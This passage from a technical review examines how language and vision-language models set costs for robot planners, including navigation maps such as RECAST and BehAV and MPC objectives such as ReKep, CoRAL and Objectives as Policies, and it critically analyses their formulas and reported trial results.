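Because the cutoff falls between 5 and 6, it also matters whether the model gives an object the same score each time. There seems to be no published test of how often an object crosses the cutoff when GPT-4o scores the same scene repeatedly. The closest work is *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, in which Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour showed 100 computer-generated images of something about to collide with a robot to four newer VLMs, including GPT-5.2. Each model rated the risk of damage to the robot and to the object from 0 to 10.

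All four models rated the risk of damage lowest for soft objects and high for animals, plants and mushrooms. They disagreed about bulky and sharp objects. GLM-4.6V rated bulky objects such as wrenches and stones as unlikely to be damaged, while the others rated the risk higher. Kiemel and colleagues call the ratings plausible, which is fair for the broad ordering, but they had no measured damage to compare them with because the objects existed only in the images. Such disagreements would matter little in a purely soft cost, but with a cutoff, replacing one model with another could change which objects the robot may push.

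### Predicting the second collision

Measuring fragility would mean breaking things, so *CaSCo* (Kumar, Liu and Sung, 2026) has a VLM or language model assign each object one risk value for how bad disturbing it would be. A physics simulator, rather than a language model, predicts what a pushed object will hit. It runs each candidate motion until everything has stopped moving, and the planner adds up the risks of all the objects that moved, including those the robot never touched. Walls and other fixed obstacles remain hard constraints.

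Suppose a carton has a risk of 2 and a glass a risk of 8 (the numbers are invented). Knocking the carton into empty space has a cost of 2, and knocking it into the glass has a cost of 10 if the glass moves too. The simulation also updates the scene, so the planner can check whether the carton has ended up in the way of the next movement. The predictions can be wrong, but CaSCo can plan again if the real objects end up too far from their predicted positions.

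Kumar and colleagues report that their planner had lower total risk and shorter planning times than the methods they compared it with. It has no equivalent of the cutoff at 6, so it may touch any movable object, and it adds up the risk scores of the objects a path disturbs. If one path disturbs five cartons for a total of 10 and another disturbs only the glass for a total of 8, the planner would take the path that hits the glass.

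It also adds a penalty for each object only once, as soon as the object has moved by more than a small tolerance. This is reasonable for a glass that has already broken, but if a harmless nudge has triggered the penalty, pushing the same glass off the table would add nothing to the cost.

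## How do mobile robots navigate with maps written from language?

A mobile robot needs a map that shows which ground will hold it, whom to give way to and which closed doors might open. Fragility scores are of little use to it because it rarely has a reason to push anything. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) gives an example in which a VLM assigns a risk of 0.1 to a path, 0.5 to grass and 1.0 to a lake. The right score also depends on the robot. In *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026), a VLM scores every pairing of terrain and robot, once for each robot and dataset.

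People are harder to score because they move and follow unwritten rules. *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to score each relevant person or object from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more immediate danger. The software then adds an oval hill of cost around each one. Someone walking the same way as the robot can get a score of −1, which turns the hill into a dip and draws the robot along behind them. This lets the robot follow local customs, such as which side of a path to keep to, without anyone writing them down.

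The VLM takes between 1.5 and 4 seconds to answer, which is too slow if someone steps out in front of the robot. A faster check detects laser points just ahead that belong to no known object and adds a large penalty around them. In six runs along a crowded 150-metre campus corridor, the human supervisor never had to pause the robot, while the five other methods needed between 2 and 24 pauses each. However, Liao and colleagues' robot spent 6.9 seconds within 0.3 metres of obstacles, compared with 4.4 seconds for one using Social Force, a much older method based on simple repulsion.

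### The four maps in RECAST

*RECAST*, published in September 2026, uses a VLM to make four kinds of judgement. A four-legged robot sends the VLM a picture from its front camera, the user's instruction and the direction of the goal. Two other vision models find the named surfaces and objects in the picture, and the software turns the answers into four maps. The paper calls the combined result a cost map, but high numbers mark good ground, so the robot looks for the path with the highest score.

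The terrain map gives each pixel the score, from 0 to 1, of the surface it most probably shows. The software blurs the map so that the scores change gradually at the edges of a surface.

The collision risk map puts a round hole where each obstacle meets the ground, with a radius of 0.25 metres in simulation and 0.4 metres on the real robot. The hole's depth is 1 minus the obstacle's score, so an obstacle with a score of 0.2 makes a hole 0.8 deep. Where two holes overlap, the software keeps the greater depth.

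For the heading map, the VLM rates each of seven vertical strips of the picture from 0 to 10. A strip gets a high rating only if it leads towards the goal over usable ground. The goal affects the combined map only through these ratings.

The passable gap map comes from pairs of objects that the VLM predicts the robot can walk between. Its value is 1 almost everywhere and rises towards 1.3 inside those gaps.

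The software multiplies the maps together:

value = terrain × (1 − collision risk) × heading × gap ÷ 1.3

The first three maps can only lower a cell's value. The gap map can raise it, which keeps narrow passages available that the collision map would otherwise rule out. Suppose, as an invented example, that a strip of pavement between two cones has a terrain score of 0.9, a collision risk of 0.5 and a heading score of 0.8. Its value is 0.28 without the gap map and 0.36 if the VLM predicts that the robot can fit through.

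Because the maps are multiplied, a cell with a terrain score of 0 also stays at 0 whatever the other maps contain, whereas in VoxPoser's sum a strong attraction could outweigh an avoidance zone. The gap map can therefore compensate for a passage's low score in the collision map, but not for a score of 0.

*NavPatch* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reopens blocked passages more directly. The robot starts with an ordinary obstacle map, and every five seconds a VLM can propose corrections to it. ADD marks something the sensors missed, such as a cable on the floor. REMOVE clears something the robot can drive through, such as a curtain, and EXTEND enlarges the forbidden area around an object such as a traffic cone. If two corrections conflict, the cell stays blocked, and REMOVE can't clear anything in the stored map of the building.

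The software also changes the map only when several images support the change. With this rule, the robot succeeded in 43 of 50 real trials, compared with 35 of 50 when the software acted on single images. The rule cut the rate of false corrections from 68.4% to 40.7%, which is still high for a system that can delete obstacles from the map.

### How RECAST chooses a path, or stops

In the main version of *RECAST*, a trained neural network called a decoder proposes ten paths, each covering the next five seconds. The software projects the paths onto a top-down version of the map and gives each one a score:

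score = current map × earlier map × alignment with the goal

The earlier map comes from the picture that the VLM analysed, which is already a few seconds old. To make the current map, the software finds the surfaces and objects again in the newest picture but reuses the VLM's earlier scores, and it rebuilds only the terrain and collision maps.

The veto uses the current map alone. In simulation, the software takes the 10th percentile of the map values on the part of each path between one and four metres ahead, which is close to the lowest value there. If that number is below a threshold (0.35 in simulation, 0.15 on the real robot), the path's score becomes zero. If every path falls below the threshold, the robot stops. A path also scores zero if it lies entirely on ground that the camera can't see.

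The current map leaves out the gap map, so a passable gap can improve a path's ranking but can't bring the path above the veto's threshold. The veto does depend on the VLM's scores for terrain and objects, so it can be wrong if the VLM misinterprets the instruction.

The paper demonstrates the veto on a sidewalk at night, with a person blocking the way. When the instruction includes "step onto the grass if the sidewalk is blocked", the grass gets a higher score and the robot turns left across it. When the instruction instead includes "never step onto the bumpy grass", the grass gets a lower score. Every candidate path then crosses either the grass or the hole around the person, so the veto rejects them all and the robot stops.

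A soft cost alone could not guarantee that result. But the veto enforces "never" only if the VLM's score is low enough. If the VLM lowered the grass's score to 0.05, the real robot's threshold of 0.15 would rule the grass out. At 0.2, a path across the grass could pass the veto and be chosen.

In a second scene, the robot was told to stay on the pavement and walked straight past a construction fence. When it was told to stay far from the fence and use the gravel if necessary, the hole around the fence grew and the robot moved onto the gravel. Both scenes are demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report how often the robot obeyed such instructions.

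### What the RECAST trials found

The simulated test had 85 episodes in a hospital, an office, a warehouse and outdoor areas with pedestrians. The team tried the same map with different planners. An MPC planner with no training succeeded in 71.8% of episodes and collided in 30.6%. With a trained decoder, the success rate was 77.6% and the collision rate was 22.4%. With a second type of decoder, the rates were 80.0% and 24.7%. The strongest earlier method, a trained navigation system called NavDP, succeeded in 66.7% of episodes and collided in 32.0%.

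*RECAST* was tested on a real four-legged robot in seven campus scenes, with five runs per scene and goals 9 to 16 metres away. It succeeded in 77.1% of the runs and collided in 28.6%, the lowest collision rate of the methods compared. NoMaD, the next most successful method, succeeded in 45.7% and collided in 42.9%.

These success rates include some runs with collisions, because a run counted as a success if the robot got within 1.5 metres of the goal in time. In the real trials, 27 of 35 runs succeeded and 10 had a collision, so at least two successful runs included a collision. Ten collisions in 35 short walks compares well with the alternatives, but is far too many for an unsupervised robot.

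The team also added the four maps one at a time, using the first decoder:

| Maps in use | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 58.8% | 35.3% |
| Terrain and collision risk | 69.4% | 34.1% |
| Terrain, collision risk and heading | 74.1% | 22.4% |
| All four | 77.6% | 22.4% |

Surprisingly, the collision map reduced the number of episodes with collisions only from 30 to 29. The heading map then reduced it to 19, possibly because the VLM gives a low rating to any strip it considers blocked, which could steer the robot away from trouble early. The gap map added three successful episodes out of 85, which could easily be chance. It is reassuring, though, that the number of collisions stayed the same when the map reopened narrow passages.

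Most of the success came from using the map to choose the path. When the decoder picked from its own ten candidates instead, with the same veto in place, success fell to 14.1%. The decoder had been trained to imitate recorded walks, and its only information about the goal came from the map.

### Other ways to use the model

Other systems request less information from the model or query it less often. *BehAV* (Weerakoon, Elnoor and colleagues, 2024) turns the rules in an instruction into costs for a walking robot. *Language as Cost* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) anticipates possible accidents. *OVerSeeC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026) plans long off-road routes from satellite images. *CATNAV* (Potnis, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) stores a VLM's answers and reuses them in similar places.

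| Work | What the model writes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| *RECAST* | Scores for surfaces, objects, headings and gaps | Repeatedly, with answers 1 to 3 seconds old when used |
| Weerakoon and colleagues | A list of rules and a score for each action | Once per instruction |
| Oh and colleagues | A list of possible hazards, scored from 1 to 3 | About every 4 seconds |
| Rana and colleagues | A program that builds the whole map | Once per instruction |
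| Potnis and colleagues | A table of risks from 0 to 1 | When the scene looks new |

### BehAV: rules from the instruction

Suppose the user tells BehAV's robot to stay on the pavement, stop for stop signs and stay away from the grass. GPT-4 separates the actions from the objects and scores how desirable each action is. "Stay on" scores close to 1 and "stop" close to 0. A smaller vision model, CLIPSeg, then finds the objects in each new image, so the complete system can run about 9.5 times a second without asking GPT-4 about the rules again. (Finding the landmark that the robot is heading for takes a separate VLM query of about six seconds.)

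The cost of a pixel is:

cost = undesirability of the action × probability that the pixel shows the object

If an instruction to avoid grass gives grass an undesirability of 0.8, a pixel that is 90% likely to be grass has a cost of 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). The paper defines this score inconsistently, first as the probability that an action is desirable and later, with the same symbol, as the probability that it is undesirable. Only the second definition works in this formula, because the first would give pavement a higher cost than grass. When a pixel could belong to several objects, the software keeps the highest cost.

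An MPC planner minimises a weighted sum of costs for the distance to the goal, obstacles and the behaviour rules. Even obstacles found by the laser scanner are a soft cost, although it rises steeply as a path gets close to them.

Weerakoon and colleagues add a firmer rule for things like stop signs, which may lie beyond the stretch of path the planner considers. If the highest cost on the map passes a threshold, the software lowers the robot's maximum speed. A cost of 0.9 reduces it to 10% of the usual maximum. The formula uses the highest cost anywhere in the image, so a stop sign off to one side could slow the robot as much as one straight ahead.

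The robot succeeded in 70% to 90% of trials across five outdoor scenarios, with at least ten trials in each. A trial counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a collision and followed the rules, a stricter standard than in *RECAST*. With the same map and a standard planner in place of the team's own, the robot still succeeded in 50% to 80% of trials, so most of the advantage seems to come from the map. In the first and third scenarios, which required the robot to stop or yield for people, the best of the other methods succeeded in 20% and 10% of trials, respectively. Some of those methods could not take such instructions.

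BehAV's behaviour map covers only what the user mentions. If the instruction doesn't mention puddles, a puddle adds no behaviour cost, and the laser scanner may not detect it as an obstacle either.

### Language as Cost: accidents that have not happened

Oh and colleagues' system identifies hazards without the user having to mention them. GPT-4o lists what might go wrong in the robot's view, such as a closed door opening or a seated person standing up and pushing back the chair. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each hazard an "anxiety score" from 1 to 3. The software then finds the hazard in the image and adds a cost around it. This cost decreases with distance and extends further for higher scores.

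At the centre of a hazard, the cost is the score divided by 3. The software compares this map with the ordinary obstacle map and keeps the higher value in each cell, so a hazard score can never lower the cost of a real obstacle. Obstacles and the centres of hazards with a score of 3 both have a cost of 1, which the paper treats as impassable. Raising a score from 2 to 3 can therefore make a discouraged area impassable, much like the change from 5 to 6 in *IMPACT*.

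In simulation, the robot faced a newly placed danger sign, a door that opened as it approached, and a chair that moved back when someone stood up. It succeeded in all ten runs of each scenario. A robot with only an obstacle map also avoided the sign every time but failed every run with the door or the chair. E2Map, an earlier system that raises costs after a bad experience, succeeded in nine of ten runs in each scenario, but it had to hit the door once before learning to avoid it.

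This clearly demonstrates that the model can anticipate a danger, but the danger appeared in every test by design. Most closed doors stay closed while a robot passes, and a robot that avoids all of them will take longer routes. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure it. In their real-world test, they built maps of a hallway and some snowy ground from recorded data, but no robot drove using those maps.

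### OVerSeeC: a map from a satellite image

An off-road vehicle may need to plan a route that extends far beyond its cameras' view. In Rana and colleagues' system, a language model reads the instruction and lists the relevant kinds of terrain. Vision models find them in a satellite image, and the language model then writes a program that combines the results into a cost map. A program can express conditions that a list of scores can't, such as "prefer grass unless it borders a building". Pixels that match none of the listed terrain get the highest cost, so the planner avoids unidentified ground where it can.

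To score each route, the team ranked the terrain types for each instruction, starting at zero for the best, and added up the ranks of the pixels along the path. If roads rank 0, grass 1 and a baseball field 2, ten pixels of grass add 10 to the total and ten pixels of baseball field add 20. The team used 50 pairs of start and end points on each map and compared its system with versions that used vision models trained on a fixed list of terrain types.

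On a map with a baseball field, which was missing from that list, the system's total was 1,881.5, against 2,949.7 for the better alternative (lower is better). On one map of familiar terrain, an alternative scored 1,923.8 and the system 2,118.2. Routes planned on hand-labelled maps had far lower totals than any of these. Their total on the baseball map was 473.7, so the system's own map still had many mistakes.

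On one map, the instruction was either "avoid river" or "river is dry", and three people drew the route they would take in each case. The system's "avoid river" route was on average 164 pixels (about 16 metres, at 0.1 metres per pixel) from the human routes for the same instruction, and 893 pixels (about 89 metres) from the human routes for "river is dry". The system accepts the statement that the river is dry without checking the image for water.

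### CATNAV: saving the model's answers

When Potnis and colleagues prompt the VLM for risk scores, they describe the type of robot, including its size and how it moves. In their examples, pavement gets a risk of 0.1, grass 0.3 and a pedestrian 0.7. The software stores each set of scores with a numerical summary of the image. When a new image is similar enough to stored ones, the software averages the scores from up to five of them instead of querying the VLM again.

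With the best settings, the robot queried the VLM for new scores only nine times in about two hours of driving. The team reports an 85.7% reduction in queries, which matches the query rates in a comparison with settings so strict that almost every image counted as new. The paper's text names a different baseline, against which scene queries fell from 16 to 9. The system also made 157 calls to the VLM to choose between paths. For each call, the planner draws up to four coloured lines on the camera image, including a deliberately "risky" one, and the VLM picks a colour.

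Across five tasks with ten trials each, the robot reached its goal in 68% of trials, compared with 58% for OmniVLA, a trained model that turns images and instructions directly into movement. In the three tasks where the team counted violations of instructions, such as walking over paper on the floor, the robot committed them in 8 of 30 trials, compared with 13 for OmniVLA. In the bench-avoidance task, however, it hit something in three of ten trials, and OmniVLA in two. The team suspects that the map assigns too little risk to narrow obstacles at a distance. Pixels that the vision model can't identify with enough confidence get a cost of zero, so a bench that it misses counts as free space. OVerSeeC makes the opposite choice for such pixels.

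### When the cheapest route is the wrong one

Some instructions don't suit a cost map. Martin, Paquet and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoPlanVLM* that a planner looking for the lowest-cost route to a goal can't represent an order to patrol a room or walk around an object. A loop adds cells to the path, and each cell adds cost, so the planner will always leave the loop out.

They also include passing an obstacle on a particular side, which is a less convincing example. Given the instruction "stay on the side of the road", OVerSeeC's program moved the lowest costs from the centre of the road to the edges. A map can express a preference about where to travel, as long as the best route still has the lowest total cost.

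Martin and colleagues have a VLM pick a series of points on an overhead image, and an ordinary planner connects them. Their system succeeded in 84.4% of tests with two robots, compared with 50.0% for the closest alternative, which also had a VLM choose points. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a cost map would have done.

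## How does a model-predictive controller use costs chosen by a language model?

A model-predictive controller can minimise anything it can calculate from a predicted motion, including angles, forces and the distance between two objects. Its objective can therefore express instructions such as "keep the cup upright" or "push with a steady force", which a cost map can't express because it stores only one number for each place. In several systems, a language model or VLM chooses which quantities to minimise and gives each a weight, and the controller searches for a motion with a low weighted total.

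In its general form, the total cost J of one rollout is:

J = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, added up over every step) + (cost of the final state)

The terms in the first bracket are running costs, and the second bracket is the terminal cost, which can also be a weighted sum. For a robot carrying a full cup, tilt would be a running cost, because the water can spill at any moment. The cup's distance from the saucer could be a terminal cost, because only the end position matters. One of the terms in the formula can also be a cost map's value at the gripper's position.

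The "final state" is the last predicted state, which usually comes well before the end of the task. In *STORM* (2021), a controller for robot arms, the terminal cost is a rough estimate of the total cost after that point.

### One planning cycle

Some of the newer systems use model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a sampling-based form of MPC. The settings that Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectives as Policies*, used for a robot arm give an idea of the scale. (This is a different Lu from the one who studied layered cost maps.)

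The controller starts with the plan from the previous cycle, drops the part the robot has already carried out, and repeats the last command to fill the gap at the end. It then makes 1,000 variations by adding random noise to the commands. A physics simulator runs each variation for 600 steps of 2 milliseconds, or 1.2 seconds, and the software calculates J for each one. MPPI combines the variations into one plan, and the robot carries out the first 0.08 seconds of it before the next cycle.

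To combine the variations, MPPI takes a weighted average in which cheaper rollouts count for more:

weight = exp(−(J − lowest J) / temperature)

The software then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are only two rollouts, with costs of 10 and 12, and the temperature is 1. Their weights before scaling are 1 and 0.135, so the first rollout contributes 88% of the new plan. Now suppose the sampled motions stay the same, but a VLM adds a term that raises the first rollout's cost by 3. The costs become 13 and 12, the weights before scaling become 0.368 and 1, and the second rollout contributes 73%.

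The effect of the penalty of 3 depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 10, the same penalty would reduce the first rollout's share only from 55% to 48%. Lu and colleagues' controller sets the temperature to 1 at the start of each stage of a task and then adjusts it, so the penalty's effect can change during the stage.

Because the formula subtracts the lowest cost, adding the same penalty to every rollout doesn't change the weights. The plan is an average of the rollouts, so it may not match any motion the software simulated. If half the good rollouts pass a vase on the left and half on the right, their average may go straight through it. A low temperature makes this less likely, because the lowest-cost rollout then gets most of the weight.

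### Choosing the weights and targets

The language model can do quite a small part of this work. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote a fixed set of terms themselves and let GPT-4 choose the settings. They maximise a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed:

reward = −(w₁ × size of r₁ + w₂ × size of r₂ + …)

Each r is a residual, the gap between a measurement and its target. If the target height for a robot's body is 0.5 metres and the body is at 0.3 metres, the gap is 0.2 metres. GPT-4 chooses the target and the weight, but it doesn't write the formula for the residual.

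GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the motion in ordinary English, then turns the description into code that sets the weights and targets. Without the first step, GPT-4 often left out something essential. When the instruction was to open a drawer, it rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand towards the handle. A controller that looks only a second or so ahead can't easily recover from this omission. If no sampled motion reaches the handle, the drawer stays shut in every rollout, so the controller can't use the "open drawer" term to choose between them.

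Yu and colleagues tested their system on 17 simulated tasks, nine with a four-legged robot and eight with a robotic hand on an arm. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten sets of settings and the controller ran each set 50 times. They report that the system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a version of Code as Policies that used ready-made actions. Users could also watch the motion and correct it, and one user taught the four-legged robot to moonwalk in four instructions.

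They also demonstrated pushing and grasping on a real arm. In simulation, the controller had found movements that real hardware couldn't perform, so the team added another term to the sum to favour steady motion.

### Suggesting motions as well as scoring them

A cost can only rank the motions that the controller samples, so if all 1,000 variations are bad, the controller will still choose a bad one. *VLMPC* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses a VLM to propose candidate action sequences from an instruction or a picture of the goal. A small video-prediction model then generates the images that the camera would record during each sequence, and a cost function based partly on the VLM scores those images.

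The controller uses predicted video instead of a physics simulation, but predicting the video takes a lot of computation. According to *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025), which extends the method, predicting video step by step makes longer tasks difficult. Traj-VLMPC, a faster variant, leaves out the video, which may make it less reliable when something unexpected happens.

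*CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) makes the search more efficient by having a language model suggest where to touch an object as well as write the cost function. In one task, a robot arm has to flip a box by pressing it against a wall. When the model wrote only the cost function, the gripper travelled 3.69 metres in 199 control steps, compared with 1.33 metres in 32 steps when the model also suggested roughly where to touch the box. The suggestion is a soft cost that attracts the gripper to part of the box's surface, so the controller can still choose a different contact point if it finds a better one.

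### Are ReKep's constraints really constraints?

*ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same team as VoxPoser, replaces VoxPoser's grids with relations between points. Vision models place numbered points on the objects in a picture, for example on the handle and spout of a teapot. GPT-4o then writes short Python functions that compare the points' positions. For pouring tea, one function might require the spout to finish 10 cm above the cup, and another might require the teapot to stay upright on the way. Each function returns a number, and zero or less means the robot has met the requirement.

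The paper states the planning problem as:

minimise the other costs, subject to f(points) ≤ 0 for every requirement f

The other costs include collision avoidance and path length. GPT-4o's requirements are soft costs in practice, although they are hard constraints in this form. According to the appendix, the solver receives them as cost terms with large weights.

The demonstration code that Huang and colleagues released adds up the violations at all the positions it checks along a path and multiplies the total by 200. Each metre of path length adds 4 to the cost. If a function measures distance in metres, breaking the requirement by 1 cm at a single position adds 2, the same as half a metre of extra travel. Most violations would last for several positions and add more, so the planner would rarely accept one just to shorten the path. However, if every path breaks some requirement, the solver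 will still return one with a low total cost.

After solving, the code compares each violation with a tolerance of 0.0001 and marks the solution as failed if any is larger. The path solver still returns the path, along with a list of the violations. The failure mark only prevents the software from starting its next search from that solution. To stop the robot from following the path, the program that called the solver would have to inspect the list itself.

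ReKep has a firmer mechanism for recovering from mistakes, which checks in every control cycle whether the requirements for the current stage still hold. If someone takes the teapot out of the gripper, the robot returns to an earlier stage and grasps it again. Lower costs elsewhere in the sum cannot override this check, but it acts only after a requirement is broken. In the demonstration settings, the check's tolerance is 0.10, which would be 10 cm for a function that measures distance in metres.

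Huang and colleagues tested seven tasks on real robots, with ten trials each. The robots succeeded in 31 of 70 trials with requirements from GPT-4o and 48 of 70 with human-written requirements. VoxPoser, which the team adapted for these tasks, succeeded in 7. The difference between 31 and 48 suggests that GPT-4o often made mistakes in choosing the points and relations. The robots still failed in 22 trials with human-written requirements, and losing track of the points was the largest source of error overall.

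### Revising the costs during a task

Like VoxPoser's programs, ReKep's functions stay the same while the robot works, even if they are wrong. CoRAL instead lets a language model rewrite the objective after the robot fails.

The language model isn't restricted to a fixed list of terms. For a pushing task, it might penalise the object's distance from its target, every step in which the gripper isn't touching the object, and the effort of moving. A separate VLM estimates each object's mass and friction for the simulator. The MPPI controller plans ten times a second, while the language model runs about once a second. After a set number of failed attempts, the language model receives a log of them and can change the weights, the terms, the contact point or the estimates of mass and friction.

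In simulation, CoRAL succeeded in 50 of 60 trials across six tasks. Without revision it succeeded in 25, and Language to Rewards succeeded in 29. A human expert who wrote separate costs for each stage of each task succeeded in 57. Revision seems to matter a great deal on these tasks, several of which depend on contact forces that are hard to predict from a picture. In a separate test, the team deliberately set the mass of a 0.25 kg cutting board to 2 kg in the simulator, and after several rounds the language model's estimate came close to the true mass.

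Letting the language model write any formula also caused failures. It occasionally gave one term 1,000 times the weight of another, so the smaller term had almost no effect on MPPI's output. Cicek and colleagues therefore prompted the model to justify the relative importance of each term and to keep the weights within a similar range, typically 0.1 to 10. The model may not follow this instruction, and the range still allows one weight to be 100 times another.

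### A library of twelve terms

*Objectives as Policies* (OaP) returns to a fixed list of cost terms but still allows revision. The software first builds a simulated copy of the scene, reconstructing each object's shape from camera images and using a VLM to estimate density and friction. GPT-5.6 Sol then receives the instruction, the scene and a library of 12 cost terms. These include the distance between two points, the angle between two directions, whether both fingers are touching an object, and whether a tool rather than the robot is touching the target.

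The language model writes a program as a sequence of stages, each with running costs, terminal costs and thresholds for moving to the next stage. In a task where the robot places a blackboard eraser on a box, one stage carries the eraser to a point 46.5 mm above the centre of the box's top. The running costs favour the right position, the right angle, a closed gripper and contact with both fingers. The terminal costs require a firm hold and a position within 10 mm of the target.

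Each term starts from a residual r, as in Language to Rewards, and a scale s that removes the units. The threshold is τ:

running cost = √(1 + (r/s)²) − 1

terminal cost = (max(0, r − τ) / s)²

Suppose the scale is 20 mm (an invented value) and the threshold is 10 mm. When the eraser is 30 mm from its target, the running cost is 0.80 and the terminal cost is 1. At 8 mm the terminal cost is zero, but the running cost is 0.08, which still favours moving the eraser closer to the exact spot. At 200 mm the running cost is about 9 and the terminal cost about 90. Because the running cost grows much more slowly than the terminal cost, a single large error is less likely to outweigh every other running term.

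A separate program checks the thresholds and starts the next stage only when the robot has met all of them. Unlike ReKep, OaP has no explicit way to return to an earlier stage, for example if the eraser slips out of the gripper after the grasping stage has finished.

Lu and colleagues also add their own penalties to every stage, for abrupt commands, fast joints, large contact forces and movement of objects that the VLM hasn't listed as movable. Their controller enforces only the command limits as hard constraints and treats everything else as a soft penalty, although they write in their introduction that physics-based control ensures safety by building constraints directly into planning.

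### Testing a program before the robot moves

GPT-5.6 Sol reviews its first draft of the program once before any simulation. It checks whether each stage can start from the position where the previous one ends, and looks for conflicting objectives. The controller then runs the program in the simulated scene. If the attempt fails, the model receives six snapshots of it, with the positions, contacts and residuals, and revises the program. In one trial it removed a leftover "object held" cost that had prevented the robot from putting the eraser down.

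The team ran ten trials for each of four tasks: placing the eraser, tilting a cup, pushing a box directly, and pushing the box with the eraser.

| Revisions allowed after failed attempts | Without self-review | With self-review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% |
| One | 77.5% | 85% |
| Two | 90% | 90% |
| Five | 95% | 97.5% |

Self-review raised the number of first-attempt successes from 20 to 26 out of 40. The whole gain came from two tasks, placing the eraser and pushing the box directly. A difference of six trials could be due to chance. After two revisions, the success rate was the same with and without self-review, so self-review may mainly save a simulated attempt or two.

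The rise from 65% to 90% doesn't establish that the details of a failed attempt help, because Lu and colleagues didn't compare revision with a fresh start. The percentages are cumulative, so a trial counts as a success if any attempt so far has worked, and asking for a new program after each failure would also raise the total. With self-review, the first-attempt success rates for the four tasks were 90%, 40%, 70% and 60%. If every new attempt at a task had the same independent chance of success, about 92% of trials would succeed within three attempts, slightly more than the 90% observed with two revisions. Real failures may not be independent, though, because a flaw in the simulated scene could make every program fail.

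The evidence for the library is stronger. Removing it lowered first-attempt success from 50% to 20% without self-review, and from 65% to 35% with self-review. Limiting the model to the library's 12 terms made its programs considerably more reliable, at least for tasks that those terms can describe.

### How the methods compare

Lu and colleagues ran the earlier methods on the same four tasks in simulation. They also tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which, like OmniVLA, output movements directly.

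| Method | Place eraser | Tilt cup | Push box | Push with tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OaP, two revisions | 10/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| CoRAL, adapted | 7/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 | 8/10 | 77.5% |
| ReKep | 9/10 | 6/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 | 42.5% |
| Language to Rewards | 2/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 | 2/10 | 27.5% |
| π0.5 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0% |

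OaP did best, but it beat CoRAL by only five trials out of 40, which could easily be chance. Cicek and colleagues hadn't released all of their code, so Lu and colleagues rebuilt CoRAL from the published description, and the original might do better or worse. Before any revisions, OaP scored 65%, below CoRAL's 77.5%. This suggests that responding to failure matters at least as much as the choice between a library and free-form costs.

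ReKep's total is low mostly because of the two pushing tasks. Its planner assumes that an object in the gripper moves rigidly with it and that everything else stays still, and its prompt for GPT-4o includes the rule that the robot must grasp an object before moving it. So Huang and colleagues did not design ReKep to push a box directly. On the other two tasks, ReKep succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and OaP in 17.

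The comparison with the vision-language-action models is even weaker, because the team used released versions without further training on these scenes. The team did fairly keep the robot and camera arrangement the models were designed for, and π0.5 placed the eraser every time. But the results don't show how well either model would do on the other tasks after further training on them.

These percentages all come from four tasks, and each task used the same simulated scene in all ten trials. They measure how consistently a method solves those four problems, and are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a new kitchen.

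### From simulation to a real arm

For the hardware test, Lu and colleagues chose five programs per task that had succeeded in simulation. They ran each program twice on a real arm, once after moving the objects slightly and once after moving them further. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 runs with the small changes and 15 of 20 with the large ones.

The 80% success rate covers only programs that had passed a test, so it excludes instructions for which the VLM never produced one. If 90% of trials yield such a program within two revisions and 80% of those then work on the real arm, the overall success rate would be about 72%. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different experiments.

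Most failures in three of the four tasks came from poor grasps. The team suspects that the VLM's friction estimates were wrong, particularly for a 3D-printed cup that the simulated gripper held firmly but the real one dropped. Testing a program in simulation can't catch this kind of error, because the simulator uses the same estimate. CoRAL can correct its friction estimate after a real grasp slips, but OaP keeps the program fixed once the real robot starts. Lu and colleagues list updating the simulated scene during execution as future work.

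## How can one word change what the robot is trying to do?

The words "near" and "avoid" don't define a cost function. Before a planner can use them, a person or a language model has to choose a distance, a strength and a shape for the cost. Different choices give the robot different objectives for the same instruction.

### Three meanings of "near"

Suppose a user asks a robot to "put the cup near the laptop". Let d be the gap in metres between the cup and the closest edge of the laptop. A language model could reasonably write any of three costs, shown here with an invented distance of 15 cm:

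| Gap | d | \|d − 0.15\| | max(0, d − 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (touching) | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 cm | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 15 cm | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first cost is lowest when the cup touches the laptop, which few people would want if the cup were full. The second is lowest on a ring 15 cm from the laptop, so a cup touching the laptop scores no better than one 30 cm away.

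The third cost is zero everywhere within 15 cm, so the cup's position inside that area depends only on the other terms. If one of them penalises effort, the robot will probably put the cup down just inside the boundary, on whichever side it came from. If another draws the cup towards the user, who is sitting at the keyboard, the cup may end up against the laptop after all.

In *Objectives as Policies*, Lu and colleagues give the language model a library of cost terms, one of which, "target distance", can produce all three patterns. It measures how far the gap between two points is from a target. As a running cost, a target of 0 pulls the points together and a target of 0.15 m produces the ring. As a terminal cost, a target of 0 with a threshold of 0.15 m makes the cost flat inside the boundary. The language model chooses these settings, so two programs for the same sentence could use the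 same term but put the cup in different places.

The language model also picks the two points. If it picks the objects' centres, a cup placed 15 cm to the side of the laptop's centre would stand on the laptop, because a laptop 32 cm wide extends 16 cm to either side.

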